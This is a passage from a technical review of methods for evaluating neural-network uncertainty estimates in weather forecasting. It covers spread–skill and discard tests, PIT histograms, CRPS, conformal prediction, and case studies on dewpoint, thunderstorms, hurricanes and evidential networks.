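The monotonicity fraction is perfect even if the error falls by only a trivial amount at each step. The discard improvement measures the size of the fall, but it depends only on the first and last errors and the number of steps, because the intermediate errors in its sum cancel, leaving (ε₁ − ε*ₙ*)/(*n* − 1). In one of the tutorial's examples, a dropout network's error usually rose as cases were removed, but a large drop between the 80% and 90% levels still gave it a positive discard improvement. Haynes and colleagues advise always using the two scores together.

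The discard test checks only the ranking of cases, so a badly overconfident network can pass it. Halving every spread would leave the result unchanged. A network can also do well on the spread–skill plot, which checks only calibration, when its spread cannot help a forecaster tell a safe prediction from a risky one. If it gives every case the same spread, equal to its overall RMSE, its single point lies on the diagonal. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) gives a similar example, with constant-width intervals around data whose scatter varied. The 68% intervals contained 65% of the outcomes, although they were too wide in some places and too narrow in others.

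Forecasters can also use the discard test to decide when to use a network's prediction. They do not know the error of today's prediction, but they know its spread. Suppose the largest acceptable RMSE is 1.0, and past data show that the error stays below this once the most uncertain 30% of cases are removed. The forecaster can find the spread that separates those cases from the rest, use the network only when its spread is below that value, and otherwise use another method. The limit applies to the average error of the remaining predictions, so a case just under the threshold may well have a typical error above 1.0. The threshold's reliability also depends on how closely future weather resembles the test data.

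### Where in the distribution does the truth fall?

The probability integral transform (PIT) is the predicted probability of an outcome at or below the one that occurred. If the predicted distribution is normal with a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, an outcome of 13 °C has a PIT of 0.93. If the estimates are calibrated, all PIT values are equally common, so their histogram is flat. Peaks at both ends mean that outcomes fall in the tails too often, so the predicted distributions are too narrow. A hump in the middle means they are too wide. Too many low values mean the predictions are too high.

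The calibration deviation measures the distance from a flat histogram with *K* bins:

PIT deviation = √[(1/*K*) Σ*ₖ* (*Nₖ*/*N* − 1/*K*)²]

The root-mean-square deviation of a ten-bin PIT histogram from a flat one cannot exceed 0.3, even if every outcome lands in the same bin, so values that look small can matter. The histogram does not work for yes/no events, because an outcome of 0 or 1 always lies at one end of a range of predicted probabilities.

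A histogram can also be flat because errors cancel. Haynes and colleagues cite an example from Hamill (2001) that mixes some forecasts that are too high, some that are too low, and some that are centred correctly but too wide. Suppose that outcomes scatter around the correct forecast with a standard deviation of 1. Forecasts that are 0.5 too high or too low, with a spread of 1, have an RMSE of about 1.12, so the spread–skill plot would show them as overconfident. Centred forecasts with a spread of 1.3 have an RMSE of 1, so the plot would show them as underconfident. The histogram of the mixture could still be nearly flat.

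### Scores for the whole distribution

The CRPS serves as a score as well as a loss, and is in the units of the quantity predicted. The ignorance score uses only *f*(*yᵢ*), the probability density that the network gave to the outcome of case *i*:

IGN = −(1/*N*) Σ*ᵢ* log₂ *f*(*yᵢ*)

The ignorance score is the average of the negative log-likelihood loss used to train parametric networks, but with a base-2 logarithm, so its unit is the bit. A forecast that scores one bit lower than another gave the outcome twice the density, as *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration* (2015) explains. The CRPS also gives credit for probability placed near the outcome, so the two scores can rank forecasts differently.

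Both scores reward accuracy as well as good uncertainty estimates. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that when Gal and Ghahramani introduced Monte Carlo dropout, it matched or beat its rivals on log-likelihood on all ten datasets. But it also had the lowest RMSE on nine of them, so its better log-likelihoods may have come from better central predictions.

### Four networks compared

Haynes and colleagues tried the tools on four networks. They used the same artificial dataset with skewed scatter on which they had compared the normal and SHASH distributions. They trained the dropout network to minimize the mean squared error.

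| Score | Better | Normal | SHASH | CRPS ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE skill score | Higher | 0.847 | 0.844 | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Spread–skill ratio | Near 1 | 0.769 | 0.759 | 0.789 | 0.363 |
| Spread–skill reliability | Lower | 0.079 | 0.110 | 0.114 | 0.993 |
| Monotonicity fraction | Higher | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.300 |
| Discard improvement | Higher | 0.185 | 0.187 | 0.176 | 0.019 |
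| PIT deviation | Lower | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.064 |
| CRPS | Lower | 0.748 | 0.737 | 0.717 | 0.892 |
| Ignorance score | Lower | 1.678 | 1.728 | 1.775 | 4.886 |

The networks' central predictions are almost equally good, so the other differences come mainly from the uncertainty estimates. Dropout has the worst value on every score. Its average spread is only 36% of its RMSE, and removing its most uncertain cases usually increased the error. Its CRPS is 19% to 24% higher than those of the other networks. The gap is larger in the ignorance score, where dropout is just over three bits worse, meaning that the other networks typically gave about nine times as much probability density to the observed value. This result was expected for dropout with an ordinary loss.

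The order of the other three networks depends on the score. The ensemble has the best CRPS, followed by SHASH and then the normal distribution, and the ignorance score reverses this order. The ensemble was trained to minimise the CRPS, so its lead on that score is unsurprising. The differences are also small. The best and worst of the three differ by 0.1 bits on the ignorance score, or about 7% in density, and the comparison does not show how much the scores would change if the networks were trained again.

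Their ratios of 0.76 to 0.79 suggest clear overconfidence, but their reliability scores suggest much less. With no cases discarded, their RMSE was above 1, so their average spread was more than 0.2 below it. Within the bins, spread and error differed by only about 0.1 on average. Much of the shortfall probably comes from comparing a plain average of spreads with an RMSE, as with network A above.

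### Faults in the measures

Haynes and colleagues warn that the standard deviation can be misleading when the predicted distribution is far from normal. In the earlier example, the outcome is either 2 or 6, with equal chances. A forecast with half its probability on each value has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Its mean is always wrong by 2, which equals the standard deviation, so its result on the spread–skill plot is perfect. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gets the same result, although it is densest around 4, where no outcome falls. The CRPS is better for the correct forecast (1.0) than for the normal one (about 1.2). Haynes and colleagues suggest using the full histogram in place of the standard deviation, but leave open how to build that into the plot.

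They also give the ignorance score a range from 0 upwards, with 0 as the ideal. That range is correct for probabilities of categories, which cannot exceed 1, but the score can be negative for a continuous quantity because a probability density can exceed 1. For example, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, centred exactly on the outcome, has a density of about 4 there and an ignorance score of about −2. The formula for normal forecasts in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* by Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2014) gives the same value. The score also depends on the units, so converting a forecast from Celsius to Fahrenheit adds about 0.85 bits. Only differences between the scores of forecasts of the same quantity, in the same units, have a clear meaning.

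*Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) makes the same mistake as the tutorial and gives zero as the perfect score. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) instead splits the expected score into a calibration term and a sharpness term, and notes that the sharpness term should be as negative as possible.

Siegert and colleagues found that ensemble size also affects the score when the normal distribution's mean and variance come from an ensemble. Small ensembles estimate these poorly, so larger ones get better scores even when both sample the same distribution. With five members, the average penalty was about 0.7 bits. In a test on European summer temperatures, large ensembles drawn from past climate got better uncorrected scores than smaller ones from a physical model. Siegert and colleagues derived a correction that removes the effect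 of ensemble size.

The spread–skill plot has a more serious problem with yes/no events, for which Haynes and colleagues also recommend it. Suppose an event has a 10% chance every day, and a network always gives a probability of exactly 0.1, with no spread. It is wrong by 0.9 on a tenth of the days and by 0.1 on the rest, so its RMSE is

√(0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.3

This network looks overconfident on the plot, although its probability is exactly right. The error includes the randomness of the event itself, while the spread covers only uncertainty about the probability. If the central probability *p* is correct, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*). This is also the largest possible variance for a set of probabilities with mean *p*, reached only if every member predicts either 0 or 1. A network whose members predict a range of plausible values, such as 0.05 to 0.15, will therefore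 look overconfident no matter how good those predictions are.

Training a network to estimate uncertainty poses a similar difficulty to the spread–skill plot, because the data contain outcomes but not the true probabilities. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) studied networks that output a distribution over probabilities. They concluded that there seems to be no loss function, computed from single outcomes, that rewards a network for accurately representing its uncertainty about a probability.

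### Errors that cancel across cases

Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, show that a forecast can pass several tests and still be unreliable. They studied ensembles in general, at Canada's environment ministry. In one example, the outcomes vary around their long-term average with a standard deviation of 1 and the ensemble members with a standard deviation of 2, so the members exaggerate departures from the average. The correlation is 0.9 both between any two members and between each member and the outcome.

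Their formulas give this ensemble a spread of about 0.63 and an RMSE of about 1.0, so it looks overconfident. The right remedy is to halve each member's departure from the average, which reduces both the spread and the RMSE to about 0.32. Adding random noise to the members until the spread reaches 1.0 also makes the spread equal the error, and it flattens the rank histogram, the ensemble version of the PIT histogram, but it makes the forecasts worse.

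The attributes diagram would show the fault even after someone adds the noise, because the observed value still rises by only about half a unit for each unit increase in the mean prediction. This is a practical reason to keep a check on the central prediction among the tools for testing uncertainty estimates.

Dirkson and Buehner found this problem in five-day summer temperature forecasts from Canada's operational 20-member ensemble. Over much of the southeastern United States, the forecasts varied too much from day to day, yet the spread looked almost perfect after correction for average bias. They propose separately checking the long-term mean, the long-term variance, and whether members correlate with each other as strongly as they do with the truth.

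Errors in the aleatory and epistemic estimates can also cancel, because these tests evaluate only the total uncertainty. Sluijterman and colleagues note that one estimate can be too large while the other is too small. To check the estimates at each input, they recommend repeated experiments and simulated data, for which the true function and scatter are known.

### Conformal prediction

A more direct test of calibration is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) measured the coverage of three leading global models, GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS, in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*. They point out that a model can have a good CRPS or spread–skill ratio and still be uncalibrated. In most cases, the models' 90% intervals contained the actual outcome less than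 90% of the time.

Their remedy, conformal prediction, uses past errors to widen or narrow the intervals until they reach the chosen coverage. It does not require retraining the model or assuming a particular shape for the distribution. In *Valid Error Bars for Neural Weather Models using Conformal Prediction*, Gopakumar, Oskarrson and colleagues (2024) had already applied a simple version to a model of the Nordic region that predicts a mean and a standard deviation. They compared the model's errors with its standard deviations in September 2021 and used the result to rescale the intervals for September 2022, which raised coverage of the 90% intervals from 74.62% to 91.08%.

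They also tried a model with no uncertainty estimate of its own and added error bars whose width was fixed in advance for each variable, place and lead time. Coverage was almost identical, at 91.09%, but the intervals were 18% wider on average. The error bars for sunlight stayed wide at night, when sunlight is close to zero and easy to predict. Conformal prediction can correct the average width, but it relies on a good spread from the network to distinguish easy cases from hard ones.

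A fixed correction can become outdated as seasons or the climate change. Asch and colleagues therefore update theirs after every verified forecast. In the basic form of their method, both ends of the interval move outwards by a padding *c*, which changes by

η (miss − α)

where "miss" is 1 if the truth fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, α is the intended miss rate, and η sets the size of the step. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so a miss increases the padding by 0.9η and a hit reduces it by 0.1η. The changes balance when there are nine hits for each miss. As long as the padding stays within bounds, the long-run miss rate must approach 10%. For a five-day forecast, each update has to wait five days for the outcome.

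In tests on temperature and precipitation from 2022 to 2024, average coverage typically came within 0.01 of the target within days and within 0.001 after about a month. The CRPS hardly changed and the spread–skill ratio generally improved, so the better coverage did not come from needlessly wide intervals.

The guarantee holds on average over time, but does not extend to particular kinds of weather. Asch and colleagues examined days above the 95th percentile for the place and date, where all three models had worse coverage even before correction. The correction improved coverage for extreme temperatures but left some error, and it made only a marginal difference for extreme precipitation. The correction also treats each place, variable and lead time separately, so the corrected intervals do not show how likely two neighbouring towns are to flood on the same day, for example.

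## What the methods achieved on real weather problems

On artificial data, three of the methods gave similar uncertainty estimates and Monte Carlo dropout gave much worse ones. Haynes and colleagues also tried the methods on two real problems, estimating humidity at different heights and predicting thunderstorms. Other researchers, some with AI2ES funding, applied related methods to hurricanes, winter precipitation and the exchange of heat between the ground and the air.

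### Dewpoint profiles

Forecasters use the dewpoint at different heights to help judge whether thunderstorms can form. Weather balloons measure it, but launches are few and far apart. Haynes and colleagues used a network that combines dewpoint and temperature profiles from a physical weather model with satellite data and outputs a corrected dewpoint at 256 levels. They trained and tested it against balloon measurements over the central United States from January 2017 to August 2020.

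They compared four versions of the neural network. The first outputs the parameters of a normal distribution, and the second outputs those of a SHASH distribution. The third was trained on the CRPS and outputs a 60-member ensemble. The fourth was trained on the mean squared error and uses dropout, with 60 runs per case.

| Score | Better | Normal | SHASH | CRPS ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
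| RMSE (°C) | Lower | 4.97 | 5.16 | 4.89 | 4.92 |
| Spread–skill ratio | Near 1 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Spread–skill reliability (°C) | Lower | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 4.09 |
| Discard improvement (°C) | Higher | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| PIT deviation | Lower | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.142 |
| CRPS (°C) | Lower | 2.52 | 2.62 | 2.38 | 3.07 |
| Ignorance score (bits) | Lower | 4.36 | 4.40 | 4.15 | 8.81 |

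All four have a typical error of about 5 °C and an MSE skill score of 0.98. That score is less impressive than it looks, because much of it probably comes from dewpoint falling with height. An error of 5 °C gives 0.98 only if always predicting the average would be wrong by about 35 °C, which suggests that the average covers all heights together.

Dropout had a ratio of 0.17, with an average spread of about 0.8 °C and a typical error of 4.9 °C. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a stated 95% interval extends only 1.96 × 0.17 = 0.33 typical errors to either side of the prediction, so it would contain the true value about 26% of the time. The same calculation gives about 92% for a ratio of 0.88 and about 95% for a ratio of 0.98. Varying the dropout rate between 0.01 and 0.5 had little effect on the results.

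Dropout's spread gave some indication of which cases were hard, an improvement on its results with the artificial data. Removing the most uncertain cases lowered the error at every step, but only about a quarter as fast as for the other networks. Multiplying every spread by about six would correct the average width but would not change this rate.

SHASH's extra flexibility helped little. It had the best ratio and reliability, but the normal distribution scored better on RMSE, CRPS and the ignorance score. The normal, SHASH and ensemble networks were all underconfident in the few cases where their spread exceeded 8 °C. Haynes and colleagues conclude that the normal distribution is the easiest to implement and performs close enough to the alternatives to justify using it. They favour the CRPS ensemble for rare events and for outcomes whose distribution is far from normal.

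### Thunderstorms over Taiwan

In the second problem, a network predicts the probability of a thunderstorm one hour ahead at each pixel of a map of Taiwan, where pixels are about 1.25 km wide. Its inputs are satellite images taken at seven wavelengths and at three times, the last being when the forecast is made. The true answers come from an algorithm that identifies storms in radar data, and only 0.75% of pixels contain a storm.

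Haynes and colleagues trained 125 dropout networks with different dropout rates, and 90 quantile-regression networks with different sets of percentiles and loss weights. They chose the best network of each type by subjectively weighing several scores. Higher dropout rates improved the uncertainty estimates but worsened the mean predictions.

| Score | Better | Quantile regression | Monte Carlo dropout |
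|---|---|---|---|
| Spread–skill reliability | Lower | 0.027 | 0.037 |
| Monotonicity fraction | Higher | 1.000 | 0.947 |
| Discard improvement | Higher | 0.0033 | 0.0030 |
| CRPS | Lower | 0.034 | 0.020 |

Haynes and colleagues prefer quantile regression because the graphics and example maps favour it. They take its worse CRPS as a warning against relying on a single number. Another reason to distrust the CRPS here is that a network that gives useful warnings of a rare event can score worse than one that never predicts it. A forecast of 0% at every pixel would have a CRPS equal to the frequency of storms, about 0.008, which is better than either network's score.

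The other scores have weaknesses too. The spread–skill plot is unreliable for yes/no events, as explained earlier. In the discard test, removing the most uncertain tenth of the dropout network's predictions reduced the frequency of storms among the remaining pixels from 0.8% to 0.2%, so that tenth must have contained roughly three-quarters of all storm pixels. The error fell largely because few storms were left to predict, and a forecaster who ignored the uncertain predictions would lose the network's help with most storms.

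All 90 quantile networks were underconfident, and Haynes and colleagues knew of no earlier report of this problem. They left open whether the cause was quantile regression in general or something in their application. One possible cause is the loss function, which they modified because they expected the ordinary one to produce a network that almost never predicts storms.

Their expectation follows from the ordinary formula. Let *p* be the true chance of a storm, *q* the percentile level and ŷ the predicted value, between 0 and 1. The average loss is

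*p* *q* (1 − ŷ) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) ŷ

This is a straight line in ŷ, so the loss is always lowest at one end. The best prediction is 1 if *p* is greater than 1 − *q*, and 0 if it is smaller. The median would be 0 wherever a storm is less likely than not, which is nearly everywhere. These percentiles therefore describe the outcome, storm or no storm, and not the uncertainty about the storm's probability.

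The modified version, which Haynes and colleagues call the aggressive quantile loss, is

L = *q* (*y* − ŷ)² / (*y*² + ŷ²) if *y* > ŷ, and (1 − *q*)(*y* − ŷ)² / (*y*² + ŷ²) otherwise.

At a pixel without a storm, *y* is 0 and the fraction equals 1 for any ŷ above zero, so a false alarm of 99% has the same loss as one of 1%. At a pixel with a storm, a higher ŷ always reduces the loss. The formula would therefore push every percentile towards 100% if it were applied to each pixel separately, as printed.

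The trained networks did not go that far, perhaps because the software sums the numerator and denominator over many pixels before dividing. Even with this summing, a higher ŷ increases the denominator, which reduces the penalty for false alarms. The full loss also includes a separate term for a single best prediction, with a weight of 6 in the chosen network.

An example from August 2018, during Tropical Depression Luis, suggests that the modified loss was at least partly responsible for the underconfidence. The 97.5th percentile was close to 100% at every pixel, including those with no storm. Under the ordinary loss, it should be 0 wherever the chance of a storm is below 2.5%. Upper percentiles that are too high would make a network underconfident. But all 90 networks used the modified loss, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of quantile regression. Training some networks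 with the ordinary loss would help to separate the two.

The same map weakens one argument for quantile regression. In an area of weak storms, the quantile network showed a large gap between its median and 97.5th percentile, while the dropout network's two values were almost equal. Haynes and colleagues consider the large gap an advantage because weak storms are hard to identify. But if the quantile network's upper percentile is near 100% everywhere, the gap depends only on the median and adds no information about uncertainty.

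### Hurricane intensity and track

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead. It bases most of its uncertainty estimates on its errors over the previous five years. The best known is the "cone of uncertainty" on its maps, built from circles sized to contain about two-thirds of past errors. For a given ocean basin and lead time, the circles stay the same size all season, whether a storm is easy or hard to forecast.

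Researchers at Colorado State University and their partners developed networks that estimate the uncertainty of each forecast separately. The first, which AI2ES helped to fund, was for tropical cyclone intensity. It outputs a SHASH distribution for the error in the average forecast of four models. Its 12 inputs include the disagreement among those models, the sea temperature and the change of wind with height. The developers tested it on each year from 2013 to 2021 after training it on the other years.

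For two-day forecasts in the eastern and central Pacific in 2020, the middle half of the predicted distribution contained the outcome 48% of the time. The PIT deviation was 0.014, no worse than the 0.017 expected by chance from a perfectly calibrated network with so few cases. These figures may be slightly too favorable because they include some of the data used to decide when to stop training. The network's central prediction improved on the average of the models at shorter lead times, but not reliably at four and five days.

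The developers also trained a Bayesian neural network and a dropout network on the same problem. The Bayesian network did about as well as SHASH, but took 163 seconds to process 124 forecasts, while SHASH took 5. The dropout network's distributions were much too narrow, even with 75% of the hidden neurons switched off.

Forecasters can also use a full distribution to calculate the probability of a specific event, which they can't do with a single predicted value. When Hurricane Michael had winds of 50 knots in October 2018, an increase of 55 knots in two days, to 105 knots, would have counted as rapid intensification. The predicted distribution had 47% of its area above 105 knots, which is the estimated probability of rapid intensification, and Michael's winds reached 110 knots.

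Fernandez, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Errors Using a Probabilistic Neural Network*, extended the approach to a storm's position. Their network predicts a two-dimensional normal distribution centred on the official forecast. The distribution has separate standard deviations for east–west and north–south errors, and a correlation between the two errors, so the region of likely positions can be a tilted ellipse. They acknowledge a grant from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) but do not mention AI2ES.

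The dataset contains more than 40,000 forecasts from 2013 to 2023. Fernandez and colleagues trained a separate network for each basin, lead time and test year, 220 in all, so that they never tested a network on a year used to train it. The ellipses meant to contain 66% of outcomes contained very close to that share. The PIT deviations ranged from 0.011 to 0.037, above the 0.005 to 0.010 expected from perfect calibration, because some distributions were too wide and others too narrow. The expected values may be too strict because they were calculated for independent cases, and these forecasts come from only 403 storms, with new forecasts every six hours.

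The network had a lower (better) CRPS than the cone for most forecasts. For Atlantic storms at landfall, the cone's average CRPS was about twice the network's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cone, because the cone gives a single radius at each lead time, while the CRPS is a score for whole distributions. Fernandez and colleagues also had to adapt the score to two dimensions.

The comparison with the Global Ensemble Forecast System, which runs a physical model many times, is more informative because the ensemble also gives a different spread for each storm. The network and the ensemble had very similar scores. Once trained, the network needs almost no computing to turn existing forecasts into an uncertainty estimate, but it is not a replacement for physical models, because its input includes the disagreement among four of them.

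The fraction of the distribution that lies over land is the probability that the storm will be over land at that time. When Atlantic storms made landfall, the median probability was above 50% at every lead time up to five days. In the eastern and central Pacific, the median fell sharply at longer lead times. Landfalls are rare there, and the five-day data contained only 19 landfall forecasts.

The intensity and track networks together form TCANE, the Tropical Cyclone Artificial Neural-network Error model. In *Applications of a Machine Learning Model for Estimating Tropical Cyclone Track*, DeMaria, Barnes and colleagues (2024) reported on trials supported by NOAA's Hurricane and Ocean Testbed. They trained TCANE on data from 2013 to 2023 and tested it on storms from 2024. The model was mostly reliable but slightly overconfident, and both track and intensity errors were larger when its distributions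 were wider.

These trials were not fully real-time because forecasts from one input model, run by the European weather centre, were unavailable in real time. The team instead ran TCANE after the Hurricane Center released its data for each storm. TCANE was still experimental in November 2024. DeMaria and colleagues planned real-time tests for 2025 and a second version with newer input models. They also planned to test TCANE in the Hurricane Center's computing environment and to measure its effect on the centre's wind-speed probabilities.

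### Evidential networks

TCANE's distributions do not show how much of the uncertainty is aleatory and how much is epistemic. Evidential networks are meant to separate the two without the need to train several networks or run one many times. Schreck, Gagne and colleagues (2023) introduced them to weather and climate researchers in *Evidential Deep Learning* and tested them on two problems: identifying the type of winter precipitation and estimating the exchange of heat and momentum between the ground and the air.

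For precipitation, an ordinary network outputs one set of probabilities for rain, snow, sleet and freezing rain. An evidential network outputs a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. It does this by giving each type *k* an amount of evidence *eₖ*, which cannot be negative. With *K* types,

α*ₖ* = *eₖ* + 1,  *S* = Σ*ₖ* α*ₖ*,  *p̂ₖ* = α*ₖ*/*S*,  *u* = *K*/*S*

Here *p̂ₖ* is the expected probability of type *k*, and *u* is the share of belief not assigned to any type. With no evidence, each of the four types has a probability of 25% and *u* is 1. If rain and freezing rain each have evidence of 49, their probabilities are about 49% each and *u* is only 0.04. The network then has strong evidence that the two are about equally likely. If each has evidence of 1, they are still equally likely, but *u* is 0.67.

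The variance for each type splits into two parts:

aleatory = *p̂ₖ*(1 − *p̂ₖ*) *S*/(*S* + 1)

epistemic = *p̂ₖ*(1 − *p̂ₖ*)/(*S* + 1)

Schreck and colleagues trained the network on weather-model profiles paired with reports from the public, and tested it on reports from after July 2020. The network was about as accurate as an ordinary one, slightly better for rain and snow and slightly worse for sleet and freezing rain. Removing uncertain cases steadily improved the predictions of rain and snow. On a map of a storm in December 2016, uncertainty was highest where one type of precipitation changed to another, as a meteorologist would expect. The storm occurred during the period used for training and tuning, so the map is weaker evidence than the test scores.

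The aleatory part was consistently larger than the epistemic part. In an evidential network, this follows from the formulas. The epistemic part always equals the aleatory part divided by *S*, and with four types *S* is at least 4, so the epistemic part can never exceed a fifth of the total. Schreck and colleagues attribute the difference to variability in the data. Their dropout ensemble is better evidence for this, because it also showed more aleatory than epistemic uncertainty and has no such limit.

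The training loss raises a deeper problem. For each case, its main part is

Σ*ₖ* [(*yₖ* − *p̂ₖ*)² + *p̂ₖ*(1 − *p̂ₖ*)/(*S* + 1)]

For fixed probabilities, this term always falls as *S* grows, so on its own it would drive the epistemic uncertainty towards zero. A second term prevents this by penalising evidence for types that did not occur. The epistemic uncertainty then depends on the penalty's weight. For an event with two equally likely outcomes, minimising the full loss gives a *u* of about 0.89 with a weight of 1 and about 0.36 with a weight of 0.1. These values hold even with unlimited training data, although epistemic uncertainty should then disappear.

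This agrees with Bengs and colleagues' conclusion that no loss computed from single outcomes seems to reward accurate estimates of uncertainty about a probability. Schreck and colleagues found that calibration for precipitation type depended only weakly on the penalty's weight. But the total variance, *p̂ₖ*(1 − *p̂ₖ*), does not depend on *S*, so testing the total cannot show whether it is split correctly.

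For a continuous quantity, the network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The prediction is γ, and the uncertainties are

aleatory variance = β/(α − 1)

epistemic variance = β/[ν(α − 1)]

The data cannot determine this split either. If α = 3, then β = 2 and ν = 1 make the aleatory and epistemic variances both 1, while β = 1 and ν = 1/3 make them 0.5 and 1.5. Both choices give the same predicted distribution for the outcome, so they fit any observation equally well. Only the penalty distinguishes them. It is proportional to |*y* − γ|(2ν + α), so it favours a small ν, which makes the epistemic share large.

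The results for surface fluxes are consistent with this. Schreck and colleagues used measurements from a tower at Cabauw in the Netherlands to predict friction velocity and the flow of heat and moisture. The networks' central predictions were about as good as the alternatives', but their uncertainty estimates were harder to calibrate. Each quantity needed its own network and penalty weight, and the network for sensible heat, the direct transfer of warmth, remained overconfident. Most of the estimated uncertainty was epistemic, perhaps because of the penalty. A small change in the penalty's weight could reverse which flow, heat or moisture, appeared more uncertain. Some networks also gave unrealistically large uncertainties.

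These results come from the 2023 preprint, which split the Cabauw data into training and test days at random. For the version published in 2024, Schreck and colleagues used a stricter test, setting aside two whole years, 2015 and 2016. Their overall conclusion was still that evidential networks match the accuracy of standard methods and robustly quantify both kinds of uncertainty. The discard tests support using the total uncertainty to identify difficult cases, but the formulas give little reason to trust its division into the two kinds.

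The preprint also warns forecasters that a network's uncertainty estimates will be too small if it is trained on a weather model's analyses (its best estimates of current conditions) and then given forecasts as input. The penalty's weight suits the original data, and nothing in the network adjusts it to the new errors.

Schreck and colleagues released their software as MILES-GUESS, a Python package in AI2ES's public code repository. It trains evidential networks and dropout ensembles and includes several of the tests that Haynes and colleagues recommend. Users can therefore compare an evidential network with an ensemble on their own data before relying on its estimates.
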